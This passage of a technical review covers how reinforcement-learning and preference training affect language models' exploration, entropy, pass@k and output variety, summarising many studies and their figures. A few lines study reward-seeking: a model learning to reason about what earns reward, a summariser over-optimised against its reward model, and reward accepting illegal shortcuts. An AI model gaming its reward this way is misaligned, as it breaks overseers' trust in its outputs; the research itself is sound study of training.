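reward − γ log π_base(y)

which pays more for correct solutions that the base model found unlikely. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy then gives correct answers probabilities proportional to π_base^(1 − γ/β). Setting γ to half of β would cut the lead of 73 from 100 to 1 to 10 to 1. Wrong answers get no such bonus, which avoids a weakness of ordinary entropy bonuses. In Gai and colleagues' tests, an entropy bonus helped on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle with many solutions, but hurt on the mathematics test MATH500. An entropy penalty did the reverse.

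Plyusov and colleagues compared differential smoothing with their own method. Differential smoothing had a higher pass@256, 73.8%, but a lower single-attempt accuracy, 37.7% against 38.6%. It still can't give the extra reward for a rare solution until that solution appears.

Targeted adaptive replay (TAR), the method of Li, Galhotra and Cardie, collects correct solutions before RL begins. The base model attempts each problem 128 times, and the researchers store up to three correct solutions that differ as much as possible. During training, TAR checks each stored solution and trains the model to imitate it only if it has become less probable than it was under the base model. The tokens that lost the most probability get the most weight.

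On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, TAR scored 41.2% on six mathematics tests with one attempt per problem, compared with 37.9% for GRPO. Under TAR, at most 4% of the base model's correct solutions became ten or more times less probable, and TAR also helped preserve solutions to problems outside the training set. TAR recovered about 40% of the variety that GRPO had lost, measured by the number of distinct equations. Constantly replaying the stored solutions preserved slightly more variety, but accuracy fell to 37.6%. On a 0.5-billion-parameter model, TAR's single-attempt score was only 0.1 points higher than GRPO's.

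TAR cannot replay strategies the base model never produced. A strategy with a 0.1% chance of appearing in each attempt has only a 12% chance of appearing at least once in 128 attempts, so TAR protects moderately uncommon strategies better than very rare ones.

Other researchers change what the model tries. The *Guided-RLVR* method adds a small network. When the model finishes a sentence and is uncertain how to continue, the network chooses a connecting word such as "However" or "Wait" and raises its probability to one half. Across two models and two RL algorithms, this method scored 1.1 to 2.8 points higher on average than the best alternative, although its added network had supervised training that the alternatives lacked.

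In *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead begin 20% of training attempts with the first steps of a solution by a smaller, weaker model. Even a poor opening moves the stronger model away from its usual approach, so more groups of attempts contain both successes and failures. The gains over ordinary training grew with the number of attempts per problem.

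### What falling entropy does and does not reveal

Much of this work began with a simpler observation about entropy. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that test performance R rose as a model's entropy H fell, along the curve

R = −a e^H + b

with constants a and b fitted to the results. Performance seemed to be bought with entropy, and a model whose entropy reached zero could not improve beyond b − a. In experiments on eleven models without a KL penalty, Cui and colleagues saw entropy fall by 73% in the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training. By then the models had made 76% of their eventual gains.

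They also derived a cause. To a first approximation, the change in entropy is proportional to

−Cov(log-probability, advantage)

over the tokens the model might choose. Rewarding a token that was already likely concentrates the distribution, while rewarding a rare one spreads it out. A steady fall in entropy thus suggests that most of the rewarded tokens were ones the model already favoured. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL on language models, describes the result as a feedback loop: a model with lower entropy explores less, finds fewer new successes, and so reinforces an even narrower set of behaviors.

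Cui and colleagues' remedies, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, hold back updates to the tokens with the largest covariance. According to *Recipe* (2025), a page in the documentation of the training software verl, Clip-Cov raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average on seven mathematics tests from 45.8% to 50.3%, and KL-Cov raised it to 52.2%. The gains for a 7-billion-parameter model were about two points.

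Later work supports the covariance mechanism but not the idea that lower entropy improves performance. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models random rewards, unrelated to whether their answers were right. Entropy still fell because of clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can change a token's probability, but the lower entropy did not by itself make the models better.

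*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) compared six training algorithms on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Covariance correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of 44 intervals between saved versions of the models. But the algorithms' ranking by entropy did not match their ranking by accuracy. One algorithm reduced the smaller model's entropy to nearly zero within the first quarter of training, yet that model's score on MATH500 still rose from 48.6% before training to 61.0% at the end.

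Total entropy mixes variety among correct solutions with uncertainty in failed ones. Yu and colleagues found higher token entropy in failed attempts, and a model can lose that uncertainty without losing any correct strategy. So they measured the variety of correct strategies separately, as an effective number e^H, where H is the entropy over distinct correct strategies. Two equally common strategies count as 2, while a dominant one and a rare one together count as barely more than 1. After training, the models retained between 83.7% and 99.9% of their original effective number. Every algorithm reduced this number, but usually by less than the drop in total entropy would suggest. The study ran each training recipe only once and relied on a language model to judge whether the reasoning was valid.

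High entropy doesn't guarantee healthy exploration either. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) reports runs in which rewards collapsed while entropy rose. Researchers can use an entropy curve to spot problems in training, but they can't tell from it whether the model still tries a particular rare strategy.

### When a rare idea spreads

Judging by the count of successful groups, an idea's range of use seems to matter as much as its rarity. Suppose the threshold of 35 successful groups held for a large model, and a strategy succeeded in 0.1% of attempts on problems where it applied. With 16 attempts per group, the strategy would need about 2,200 groups on such problems to reach the threshold. At 256 problems per training step, that would take nine steps if the strategy applied to every problem, but about 8,600 if it applied to only one in a thousand.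 During those 8,600 steps, rewards for familiar strategies would keep lowering its probability.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when an AI system comes to reason about what will earn reward. With enough variety in the training tasks, this habit takes over even if it is rare at the start, though the rarer it is, the more variety it needs. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the reverse case, in which training can push a model away from a correct but less general strategy even though that strategy's answers earn the reward.

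Training by reward is thus good at spreading a rare habit that helps on many kinds of problem, such as changing tools after repeated failures. It is likely to suppress a rare idea that solves only one kind of problem when a familiar method also works there. If the familiar method fails, even one correct attempt using the rare idea gets a large advantage, because there are no other successes to compare it with. For an idea the model never produces, the expected count stays at zero however many attempts it makes. The model can then learn the idea only if a related success carries over, as happened with the obstacle on which one model had never tried the other tool.

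## Whether reward training narrows the problems a model can solve

Losing a rare strategy lowers a model's pass@k only on problems that its other strategies can't solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) opened the dispute over how often this happens in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave base models and RL-trained versions of them up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. The trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the base models scored higher once the attempts reached the hundreds. On two mathematics tests, at most 1% of the problems were solved by the trained model but not by the base model.

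Nearly every problem the RL-trained models solved was one the base model could also solve given enough attempts. If RL had taught new ways to reason, the trained models should also have solved problems that the base model never could. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RL makes a model produce good solutions more reliably but doesn't add any that the base model lacked. Critics can go further, because the base models solved more problems than the trained ones when both were given many attempts, so training seemed to have put some solutions out of reach.

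Hundreds of attempts at a short answer can include lucky guesses, which pass@k by itself can't distinguish from solutions. Many of these studies use the AIME, an American high school competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program guessing at random would have a 23% chance of hitting a given answer at least once in 256 attempts, and a 64% chance in 1,024. Models don't guess evenly, but one that gives a wider range of answers has more chances to be lucky, and base models give a wider range than RL-trained ones. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, counted 9.4 different final answers in 16 attempts by a base model and 8.0 by its RL-trained version. Yue and colleagues did look at the reasoning paths as well as the scores.

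### Training on problems the model already solves

In June 2026, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accepted that pass@k falls at high k but disputed what follows from it. Suppose a model solves a problem in one of eight training attempts. If its true success rate is 1/8, then

pass@256 = 1 − (7/8)^256 = 1 − 1.4 × 10^−15

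Further training cannot noticeably raise that figure. A small increase in the success rate p raises pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times that increase. For k = 256, this multiplier is 256 when p is zero and about 4 × 10^−13 when p is 1/8.

Further training on such a problem still concentrates probability on whichever solutions the model happens to sample. Chen and colleagues call this overtraining. Most updates in ordinary RLVR go to problems with at least one success, so most updates can narrow the model's range of solutions but can't add to the problems it can solve. Pass@256 would therefore probably fall even if the model had also learned to solve some new problems.

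The arithmetic is slightly oversimplified, because one success in eight attempts doesn't prove that the success rate is near 1/8. A problem with a success rate of 0.5% produces at least one success in 4% of groups of eight, and its pass@256 is only 72%. But Chen and colleagues also repeated the calculation allowing for uncertainty about p, and a problem with no successes still had about 32 times as much to gain as a problem with one.

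They tested the idea by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, on about 7,500 problems for 20 epochs, or passes through the set. The share of problems the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16% to 64%. On two other tests, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench, average single-attempt accuracy rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between epochs 5 and 20, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The base model's pass@256 averaged 79.7% on these tests, so about half of the loss occurred by epoch 5.

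Chen and colleagues also tracked individual problems. On three tests outside the training data, the base model had failed 265 problems in all 256 attempts. The trained model solved 70 of these after two epochs, but only 38 after 20 epochs. By then it also no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve. Some of these changes are noise, since a model with a 0.3% chance of solving a problem on each attempt may or may not solve it in 256 attempts. The researchers calculated that chance is an unlikely explanation when a problem goes from zero correct attempts to at least five, or the reverse. Only 3 of the 38 gains meet that standard, compared with 32 of the 152 losses, so the evidence for the losses is much stronger than the evidence for new abilities.

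A separate experiment gives more evidence that training can add new abilities. Chen and colleagues trained several versions of the model, each only on problems with a particular number of successes. Training only on problems with no observed success raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests, while training on problems with more successes tended to lower it. Standard GRPO learns nothing from a group of eight failures, but this experiment gave each wrong attempt a negative value even when all eight failed. The model therefore learned only which answers to avoid, and this moved probability towards answers it had not tried.

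Even so, a model can sometimes solve a problem on which it had no observed success. If it solves a problem 5% of the time, it will fail all of its first eight attempts 66% of the time, although its pass@256 is almost 100%. Some of the improvement may come from strengthening or protecting rare solutions that the base model already had.

### Bayesian Boundary Gating

Chen and colleagues turned the argument into a training method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), which weights each problem by how much training on it could still raise pass@k. The method begins by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely and then updates on the observed attempts. After m successes in n attempts, the weight is the expected value of the multiplier:

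weight = E[k(1 − p)^(k−1)], where p follows a Beta(m + 1, n − m + 1) distribution

With n = 8 and k = 16, the settings in the main experiments, a problem with no successes gets a weight of 6.0. One success lowers the weight to 2.1, two to 0.66 and three to 0.19. BBG skips problems with four or more successes. It also counts correct attempts at 0.3 of their usual strength, so the model learns mostly from failed attempts.

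In the table, "ordinary RL" is REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Base, one attempt | BBG, one attempt | Base, pass@256 | Ordinary RL, pass@256 | BBG, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5 | 75.6 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5 | 37.1 | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| MinervaMath | 24.4 | 37.1 | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
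| AIME 2025 | 7.4 | 9.9 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

BBG greatly improved single-attempt accuracy on three of the tests without narrowing the range of problems the base model could solve. There is little evidence that it widened that range. On those three tests, its pass@256 is within half a point of the base model's, and the ten-point gain on AIME 2025 amounts to three problems out of 30, with each method run only once. BBG also has somewhat lower single-attempt accuracy than GRPO, which reached 39.6% on OlympiadBench.

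Stopping training early is a simpler way to make the same trade-off. With a method that also gives less weight to correct attempts but trains on every problem, stopping after 5 epochs instead of 20 raised pass@256 on OlympiadBench from 73.7% to 77.4% and lowered single-attempt accuracy from 38.5% to 36.3%.

### Longer training and a much larger model

ProRL (short for prolonged reinforcement learning), an earlier reply to Yue and colleagues, argued in 2025 that RL, if it continues for long enough, lets a model solve problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. This may not conflict with the finding that extra epochs narrow a model, because the two kinds of extra training differ. Chen and colleagues' 20 epochs took only 140 training steps and repeated one set of mathematics problems, while a later version of ProRL, ProRL v2, trained for 3,000 steps on a mixture that included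 science. Long training need not narrow a model that keeps meeting problems it can't yet solve.

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, ran RL on a trillion-parameter base model without any worked examples of reasoning. During early training, pass@1024 rose and then levelled off, while single-attempt accuracy kept climbing. They interpret this as an initial discovery phase, which brings out abilities latent since pretraining, followed by a longer sharpening phase, which makes the model use them reliably.

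This is direct evidence that pass@k at large k can rise under RL, but the size of the model may not be the reason. Tang and colleagues' base model rarely wrote step-by-step solutions, so it had an obvious skill to learn. During training, they also raised the limit on answer length from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens and moved to harder problems, and they chose an algorithm that strengthens improbable tokens. Each of these could raise pass@1024 early on. They believe that pretraining sets a hard upper limit and that RL therefore can't supply a proof technique missing from the pretraining data. A curve that levels off is consistent with that view but doesn't prove it, since the curve would also flatten if the model had nothing new to learn from the training problems.

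### What a higher score consists of

Answer length matters for smaller models too. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared twenty released RL models, with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, against the models they started from. These starting models were already "thinking" models, which write long reasoning before they answer, a case that Yue and colleagues had left open. Yang split the change in single-attempt accuracy into three parts:

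change in accuracy = finishing + reliability + reach

Finishing is the gain from completing an answer before the token limit. Reliability is the gain from getting a larger share of completed answers right. Reach is the RL model's score on problems where the starting model completed all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus the starting model's score on problems where the RL model did the same.

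Under limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. On problems where the RL models did better at 4,000 tokens, they scored 68% and the starting models scored 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80% on the same problems, so they could already solve many of them but had run out of tokens at the lower limit.

Sixteen of the RL models had trained under limits that their starting models seldom hit. On physics problems, they gained an average of 3.2 percentage points from reliability and only 0.2 from finishing. Reach was small, at most 2.1 points on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems.

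Yang then examined 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved, and found that only five were real gains. Yang gave the starting model 56 more attempts at each of 121 of these problems, and it solved 87. Most of the other apparent gains disappeared when both models tried again, or came only from differences in how the answer was written.

ProRL v2 accounts for two of the five real gains. Under its own limit of 8,000 tokens, its improvement on physics came entirely from finishing more attempts. But Yang's definition of reach excludes problems that the starting model never solved and sometimes failed to finish. Counting those problems as unsolved would raise ProRL v2's reach to 6.7 points, while all the other models Yang rechecked would stay below 2. When given 64,000 tokens, the starting models of ProRL v2 and two other models with similarly tight limits solved 44% of the excluded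 problems that the RL models had solved. So the evidence for prolonged training depends partly on whether running out of tokens counts as being unable to solve a problem.

Eight attempts are too few to test the claim that base models solve more problems than RL models when given hundreds of attempts. In Yang's data, the starting models solved 85% of the problems that the RL models solved, and the RL models solved 83% of those that the starting models solved, so neither group had a clearly wider range.

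Zhang and colleagues did use hundreds of attempts per problem. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on 120 AIME problems. With one attempt, RL raised accuracy from 10.3% to 19.8%. The trained model was still well ahead of the base model at 64 attempts, but at 256 they were nearly level (61.4% and 61.6%).

They then combined the two models. Wherever the models' most likely tokens differ, the combination uses the RL model's token, and otherwise it samples from the base model. The RL model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, yet the combination recovered 90.5% of the gain in single-attempt accuracy. At 256 attempts it solved 67.5% of the problems, clearly more than the RL model, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance.

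Mixing whole answers from the two models, mostly from the RL model, did not have this effect and reached only 61.5%. The gain in accuracy can therefore be at least partly separated from the loss of variety. The useful decisions are few, and a model can adopt them without copying the RL model's habits everywhere else. One of those habits is reusing openings. The RL model's 16 attempts had an average of 3.2 different openings, compared with 15.6 for the base model. The combination is useful for research but impractical as a product, because it has to run both models at every token.

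Simply imitating the RL model's style worked much less well. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the RL model does, recovered 35% of the gain. Forcing it to write "Wait" according to a fixed rule cut its accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%. The gain depended on which choice the model made at a particular point.

### When one step depends on another

RL might give a system that can search for information a benefit that repeated guessing can't replace. To answer "What is the nationality of the director of this film?", the system must find the director before it can look up the nationality. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured pass@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each allows up to T rounds of searching.

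They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions, once with reinforcement learning (GRPO) and once by imitating expert searches, and tested each model on 100 questions of each kind, with 64 attempts per question. On chained questions like the one about the director, the starting model solved 77, the RL model 81 and the imitation-trained model 73. With one attempt, the RL model did slightly worse than the starting model (33.5% compared with 36.3%), but it overtook the starting model at about four attempts. This is the opposite of the pattern in Yue and colleagues' results.

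Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expanded what the system can do, but that conclusion rests on small numbers. After RL, the model could solve five chained questions that it couldn't solve before, and could no longer solve one that it had. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. The counts were the same for questions that needed two independent searches, so the result doesn't show that the gain is specific to chained questions.

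The comparison with imitation gives stronger evidence. Nine chained questions were solvable only by the RL model, and one only by the imitation-trained model. In 64 attempts at a question, the RL model produced an average of 45.5 different search sequences, compared with 40.1 for the starting model and 14.7 for the imitation-trained model. At least in this case, copying experts narrowed the model far more than reward did.

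### Why the results differ

The table compares models before and after training with GRPO. The last column uses 256 attempts, except for the search questions, where it uses 64.

| Study | Model and task | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 64.5% → 77.5% | 96.2% → 93.0% |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2025 | 7.4% → 10.8% | 53.3% → 46.7% |
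| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, AIME 2022–2025 | 10.3% → 19.8% | 61.6% → 61.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, AIME 2022–2025 | 19.8% → 28.3% | 68.3% → 66.8% |
| Zhai and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, chained search | 36.3% → 33.5% | 77% → 81% |

The number of attempts explains part of the disagreement. If Zhang and colleagues had stopped at 64, they would have reported a lead of 8.6 points for the RL-trained 4-billion-parameter model. Zhai and colleagues did stop at 64, so their starting model might have caught up with more attempts. Testing only 64 attempts cannot support their claim that the newly solved questions were beyond the starting model "at any sampling budget".

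The task may also matter, but the search study can't show whether it does. Its models solved 84 out of 100 mathematics problems both before and after RL, which the researchers interpret as agreeing with Yue and colleagues. But the training contained no mathematics, so this result is weak evidence of what RL on mathematics would do.

Size has not been shown to matter either. In Yang's data, four of the five largest models had more reach on physics than any smaller one. For the 32-billion-parameter model, more lenient grading removed most of the difference. The trillion-parameter result differs from the others in starting model, training data and length limits, as well as in size.

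The models' different starting points are a more promising explanation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could already solve about 80% of the OlympiadBench and MinervaMath problems in 256 attempts, so RL could make few more problems solvable but could put many out of reach. Tang and colleagues' base model had barely begun to reason step by step. Training the same model from both starting points and tracking pass@k throughout would test this explanation directly.

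### New problems and new strategies

Pass@k measures the share of problems a model solves within k attempts, and a model can start solving a new problem without a new idea, just by becoming more reliable at steps it already knows. Suppose a solution takes 40 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. It completes all 40 in 0.013% of attempts, so its chance of solving the problem within 1,024 attempts (pass@1024) is only 13%. If training raises its accuracy per step to 95%, it succeeds in 13% of individual attempts, and its pass@16 is 89%.

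Pass@k also does not detect strategies that a model gains or loses on problems it can solve either way. Yang looked directly for new steps in 57 problems that the starting model had never got right, though some of its attempts were unfinished. For each problem, a language model identified the step that made the RL model's solution work. In 56 cases, the starting model had written the same step somewhere in its attempts. No human checked the language model's judgments, but they suggest that RL mostly taught the models to use steps they already had.

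Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, found something different in a setting where they could check every step. They trained a small model from scratch on rules for rewriting strings of letters, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". The model then had to reduce a long string to one particular letter within 256 tokens. For the harder problems, the ordinary solution of applying one rule at a time exceeded this limit.

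On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems, even with 1,024 attempts each. After RL, the model could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine rules into single steps that did not appear in pretraining, such as turning "bae" directly into "a" instead of going through "bc". About 12,500 iterations into training, these combined steps became more common than the original rules, and the model increasingly reused the ones it had found.

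The reward checked only the format and the final letter, so an attempt that took an illegal shortcut could also earn full marks. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain how GRPO still filtered out most illegal steps. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and an illegal step appears in one of the successes and six of the failures. Each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58, so the net push on the illegal step is 1.73 − 6 × 0.58, or about −1.7. Training therefore discourages the step even though it appeared in a successful attempt. A model trained only to imitate the successful attempts would have learned the step, and a version trained that way did produce far more illegal steps and stopped improving earlier.

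The researchers repeated the test with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logical circuits. The starting model rarely solved circuits that were too long for the ordinary method, even with 1,024 attempts. With 16 attempts each, the RL model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at four increasingly difficult levels. Every success used at least one valid combined step. The RL model also learned to simplify "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" to X, which is correct because Y can't differ from itself. Training had never demonstrated or required that simplification, but the model applied it correctly in seven of nine circuits.

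These results conflict with Yang's less than they seem to. The pretrained model had already learned the individual rules, and the token limit kept it from solving the hard problems. Under Yang's definitions, learning to fit a solution into the limit would usually count as a gain in finishing, not in reach. The combined steps were still new in a sense that matters to the critics, since the model had no examples of them to copy and built them because they earned a reward.

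The combined steps were also close to what the model already knew. When Abdulsalam and colleagues changed the pretraining so that the model seldom saw several reductions in a row, RL did not reliably produce combined steps. This was true even when the pretraining included as many reductions overall, but scattered among other moves.

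## Which stage of training makes open-ended answers alike

A request for a story or an opinion has many good answers, so pass@k can't measure whether training has narrowed what a model offers. The best-known early report of such narrowing is a 2022 blog post, *Mysteries of mode collapse*. Its author repeatedly asked text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, "Are bugs real?" and kept getting nearly the same reply, that there is no one answer and each person must decide. The model often gave a single next token a probability above 99%. When the author rewrote part of the reply and let the model continue, it usually returned to the same ending.

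Raising the sampling temperature, which makes token probabilities more even, did not help. The replies hardly changed at 1.4 and turned into nonsense at 1.9.

The author blamed RLHF in the post's original title, but added a correction after several sources told him or her that OpenAI had not trained this model with RLHF. According to OpenAI, the model learned by imitating human-written answers and model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7.

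The correction doesn't rule out reward as a cause. The post also describes an OpenAI summariser that was trained too hard against its reward model. Its summaries followed one template and repeated misspellings such as "postponees". Raters had also chosen some of the outputs that text-davinci-002 was trained to imitate, so the raters' tastes could have shaped the model without any RL. Some of those outputs may have come from models that OpenAI had already trained with RLHF. To separate these causes, researchers would need to measure how varied the answers are after each stage of training.

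### Variety after each stage

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, did this with Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released the versions saved after each stage. They compared 13 versions, all with about 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks that included stories, summaries, mathematics and code. Each model answered every prompt 16 times. They then measured variety in four ways:

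- Wording: how many different short word sequences the answers contain, adjusted for length.
- Meaning: another model turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The score is one minus the average similarity between pairs of answers.
- Logic: whether a classifier judges that one answer implies another, contradicts it or does neither.
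- Effective number: how many completely different answers would give the same spread of meaning, from 1 to 16.

The Olmo models come in three lines. Think models first imitate about 2.3 million worked answers from two AI teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. They then go through preference training with DPO and RL with verifiable rewards. Instruct models start from the imitation-trained Think model and imitate another 2.2 million examples, which come from a wider range of sources and contain no written-out reasoning. They then go through the same two stages. RL-Zero models come from applying RL directly to the base model.

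The table shows how each stage changed variety of meaning, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Stage | Average of 15 tasks | Stories | Contested questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think: imitation | −62 | −56 | −75 | −70 |
| Think: preference training | −4 | −6 | −3 | −8 |
| Think: RL | +4 | −1 | +1 | +11 |
| **Variety left in Think** | 38 | 37 | 22 | 33 |
| Instruct: imitation | −38 | −49 | −65 | −20 |
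| Instruct: preference training | −23 | −9 | −11 | −53 |
| Instruct: RL | −5 | −4 | −1 | −1 |
| **Variety left in Instruct** | 34 | 37 | 22 | 26 |
| **Variety left after RL alone** | 93 | 100 | 95 | 71 |

Imitation caused the largest average loss of variety in both model lines. Preference training reduced variety mostly in the Instruct line, on summaries and some reasoning tasks. Its effect on stories and contested questions was much smaller than that of imitation.

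The −38 for Instruct reflects two rounds of imitation. That model started from the Think model, which had already lost 62%, and a second round on broader material brought back 24 points. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data largely determines when variety disappears, but both lines ended up with about the same amount of variety.

The order of the stages also affects the figures. Preference training removed only 4 points from Think, possibly because little was left to remove after the earlier stages. The study includes no model made by applying preference training directly to the base model, so it doesn't show how much this training removes when it comes first.

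The 93% for RL alone is weak evidence of how a reward for stories would affect their variety. None of these models received such a reward, and they had changed little in other ways too. Their accuracy on grade-school mathematics was between 50% and 61%, compared with 56% for the base model, and a language model acting as judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. In the Instruct line, RL did sharply reduce variety on grade-school mathematics, by 37 points, after preference training had added 21.

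The study also covers only one family of fairly small models at a single temperature, 0.6. It measures only final answers, so two different lines of reasoning that end in the same words count as identical. It includes no RL against a reward model trained on human preferences, the method originally blamed in the 2022 post.

Other studies partly fill that gap. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites a 2024 comparison by Kirk and colleagues in which RLHF made summaries less varied but did not meaningfully change the variety of responses to general instructions. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites work by Liu that found that variety was lost during preference training. After that stage, 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, drew answers that all meant the same thing. The Olmo results on that test agree with Liu's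 for the Instruct line, where imitation removed 8 points and preference training removed 48. In the Think line, imitation removed 66 points and preference training removed 13. So the stage that reduces variety most can differ even between two models built from the same base.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer ideas

Variety, like entropy, can fall because a model makes fewer errors or because it produces fewer ideas. To separate the two, Karouzos and colleagues repeated their measurement on only the correct answers to six tasks that a program can check. Any loss of variety that remains among those answers reflects fewer ideas.

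The split depended heavily on the task. For instructions with checkable requirements, such as a word limit, the researchers attribute 83% of the loss to real narrowing. The figure was 57–64% for mathematics, and 38% and under 10% for two programming tests. These shares are rough. The 38% figure is for the test MBPP, but the published averages for the final Think model imply about 65%.

One RL-only model did improve after longer training on code. Its success rate on HumanEval, the other programming test, rose from 1.6% to 66.5%, but the overall variety of its programs did not fall. Among correct programs, variety of meaning dropped from 0.123 to 0.071, while variety of structure barely changed, from 0.590 to 0.576. The base model's figures come from the few problems it solved at least twice, so this is weak evidence either way.

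No such split exists for stories. The base model's stories had an effective number of 6.9 out of 16, and the final Think and Instruct models' stories had 2.6. The judge preferred the trained models' stories more than 97% of the time, so some of the lost variety was probably bad writing. However, the wording measure for Think rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so two of its stories might share few phrases and still be much the same.

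*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) argues that variety matters only among outputs good enough to use. On open-ended tasks that a program could assess, models trained on preferences, especially with RL, often produced less varied outputs overall. But they produced more variety among the outputs that met a quality threshold than base models or models trained only by imitation.

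Training can give a user more variety even when the model's good answers become more alike. Suppose a base model writes 16 programs, of which two work, and those two use different methods. After training, 14 out of 16 programs work, and they use three methods. The working programs are more repetitive, but a user who asks 16 times gets three usable methods instead of two. A user who asks only once is more likely to get the dominant method.

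### How a small majority becomes a near-certainty

Preference training can narrow answers even when the raters disagree. Suppose 60% of raters prefer story A to story B, and the reference model writes both equally often. Under the formula that reward models use, a 60% preference corresponds to a difference in scores of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. The best policy under a KL penalty divides that difference by β and takes the exponential:

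odds of A to B = e^(0.405/β) = (0.6/0.4)^(1/β)

With β = 0.1, the odds of A over B are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. The model would write A 98.3% of the time, although 40% of raters preferred B. With β = 1, the odds would match the raters' 60 to 40.

In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove the general result, which applies to both RLHF and DPO. They note that developers usually choose β between 0.01 and 0.1. At β = 0.1, an 80% majority becomes 99.9999%.

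Amplifying the majority preference is sometimes right. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the preference data that Slocum and colleagues used, and much of that may be random error. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A, 40% prefer B, and the trained model writes A 98% of the time. If A is better and the 40% misjudged it, the model's output corrects their mistakes, but if they really want B, they will hardly ever get it. The reward model can't distinguish these cases because the split is the same in both.

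The formula can also make an unusual story the model's usual one, if most raters prefer it. Unusual answers become rarer because raters tend to prefer typical text, a preference that *Verbalized Sampling* measured in pairs of equally correct answers. Even if only 52% of raters prefer the more typical of two stories, the best policy writes it 69% of the time at β = 0.1 and more than 99.9% of the time at β = 0.01. Collecting more ratings wouldn't help, because a reward model that predicted the raters perfectly would still score typical text higher. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore treats this collapse as a problem with the data as well as the algorithm.

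These figures describe the best possible policy, and real training can stop well before reaching it. Preference training on Olmo 3 fell far short of removing every minority answer, and it slightly increased variety on a few mathematics and coding tasks.

Slocum and colleagues' remedy amounts to an entropy bonus. In the 60–40 example with β = 0.1, a bonus as strong as the KL penalty cuts the majority story's share from 98% to 88%. They tested it on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, which kept naming the doctor in its stories Amelia when trained with ordinary DPO. Raising the temperature to 1.4 gave more variety but also strings of non-words. Their method increased variety by a similar amount with much less damage to the text.

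### Different models, similar answers

Models often give similar answers even when different companies trained them. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. They compared the answers using embeddings, on a scale where identical texts score 1. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

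In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that these scores are hard to interpret without a suitable comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the scores of answers to unrelated requests, which are about 0.1, but any two sensible metaphors about time share a topic and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8.

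Part of the effect remains under this test, since ordinary pairs of answers to the same request had a similarity above 0.8 two to three times as often. Schaeffer and colleagues also labelled the metaphors without using embeddings. Of 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% described time as a river, compared with 90.2% in Jiang and colleagues' data from 43 models. But time was among the least varied of the twelve topics tested.

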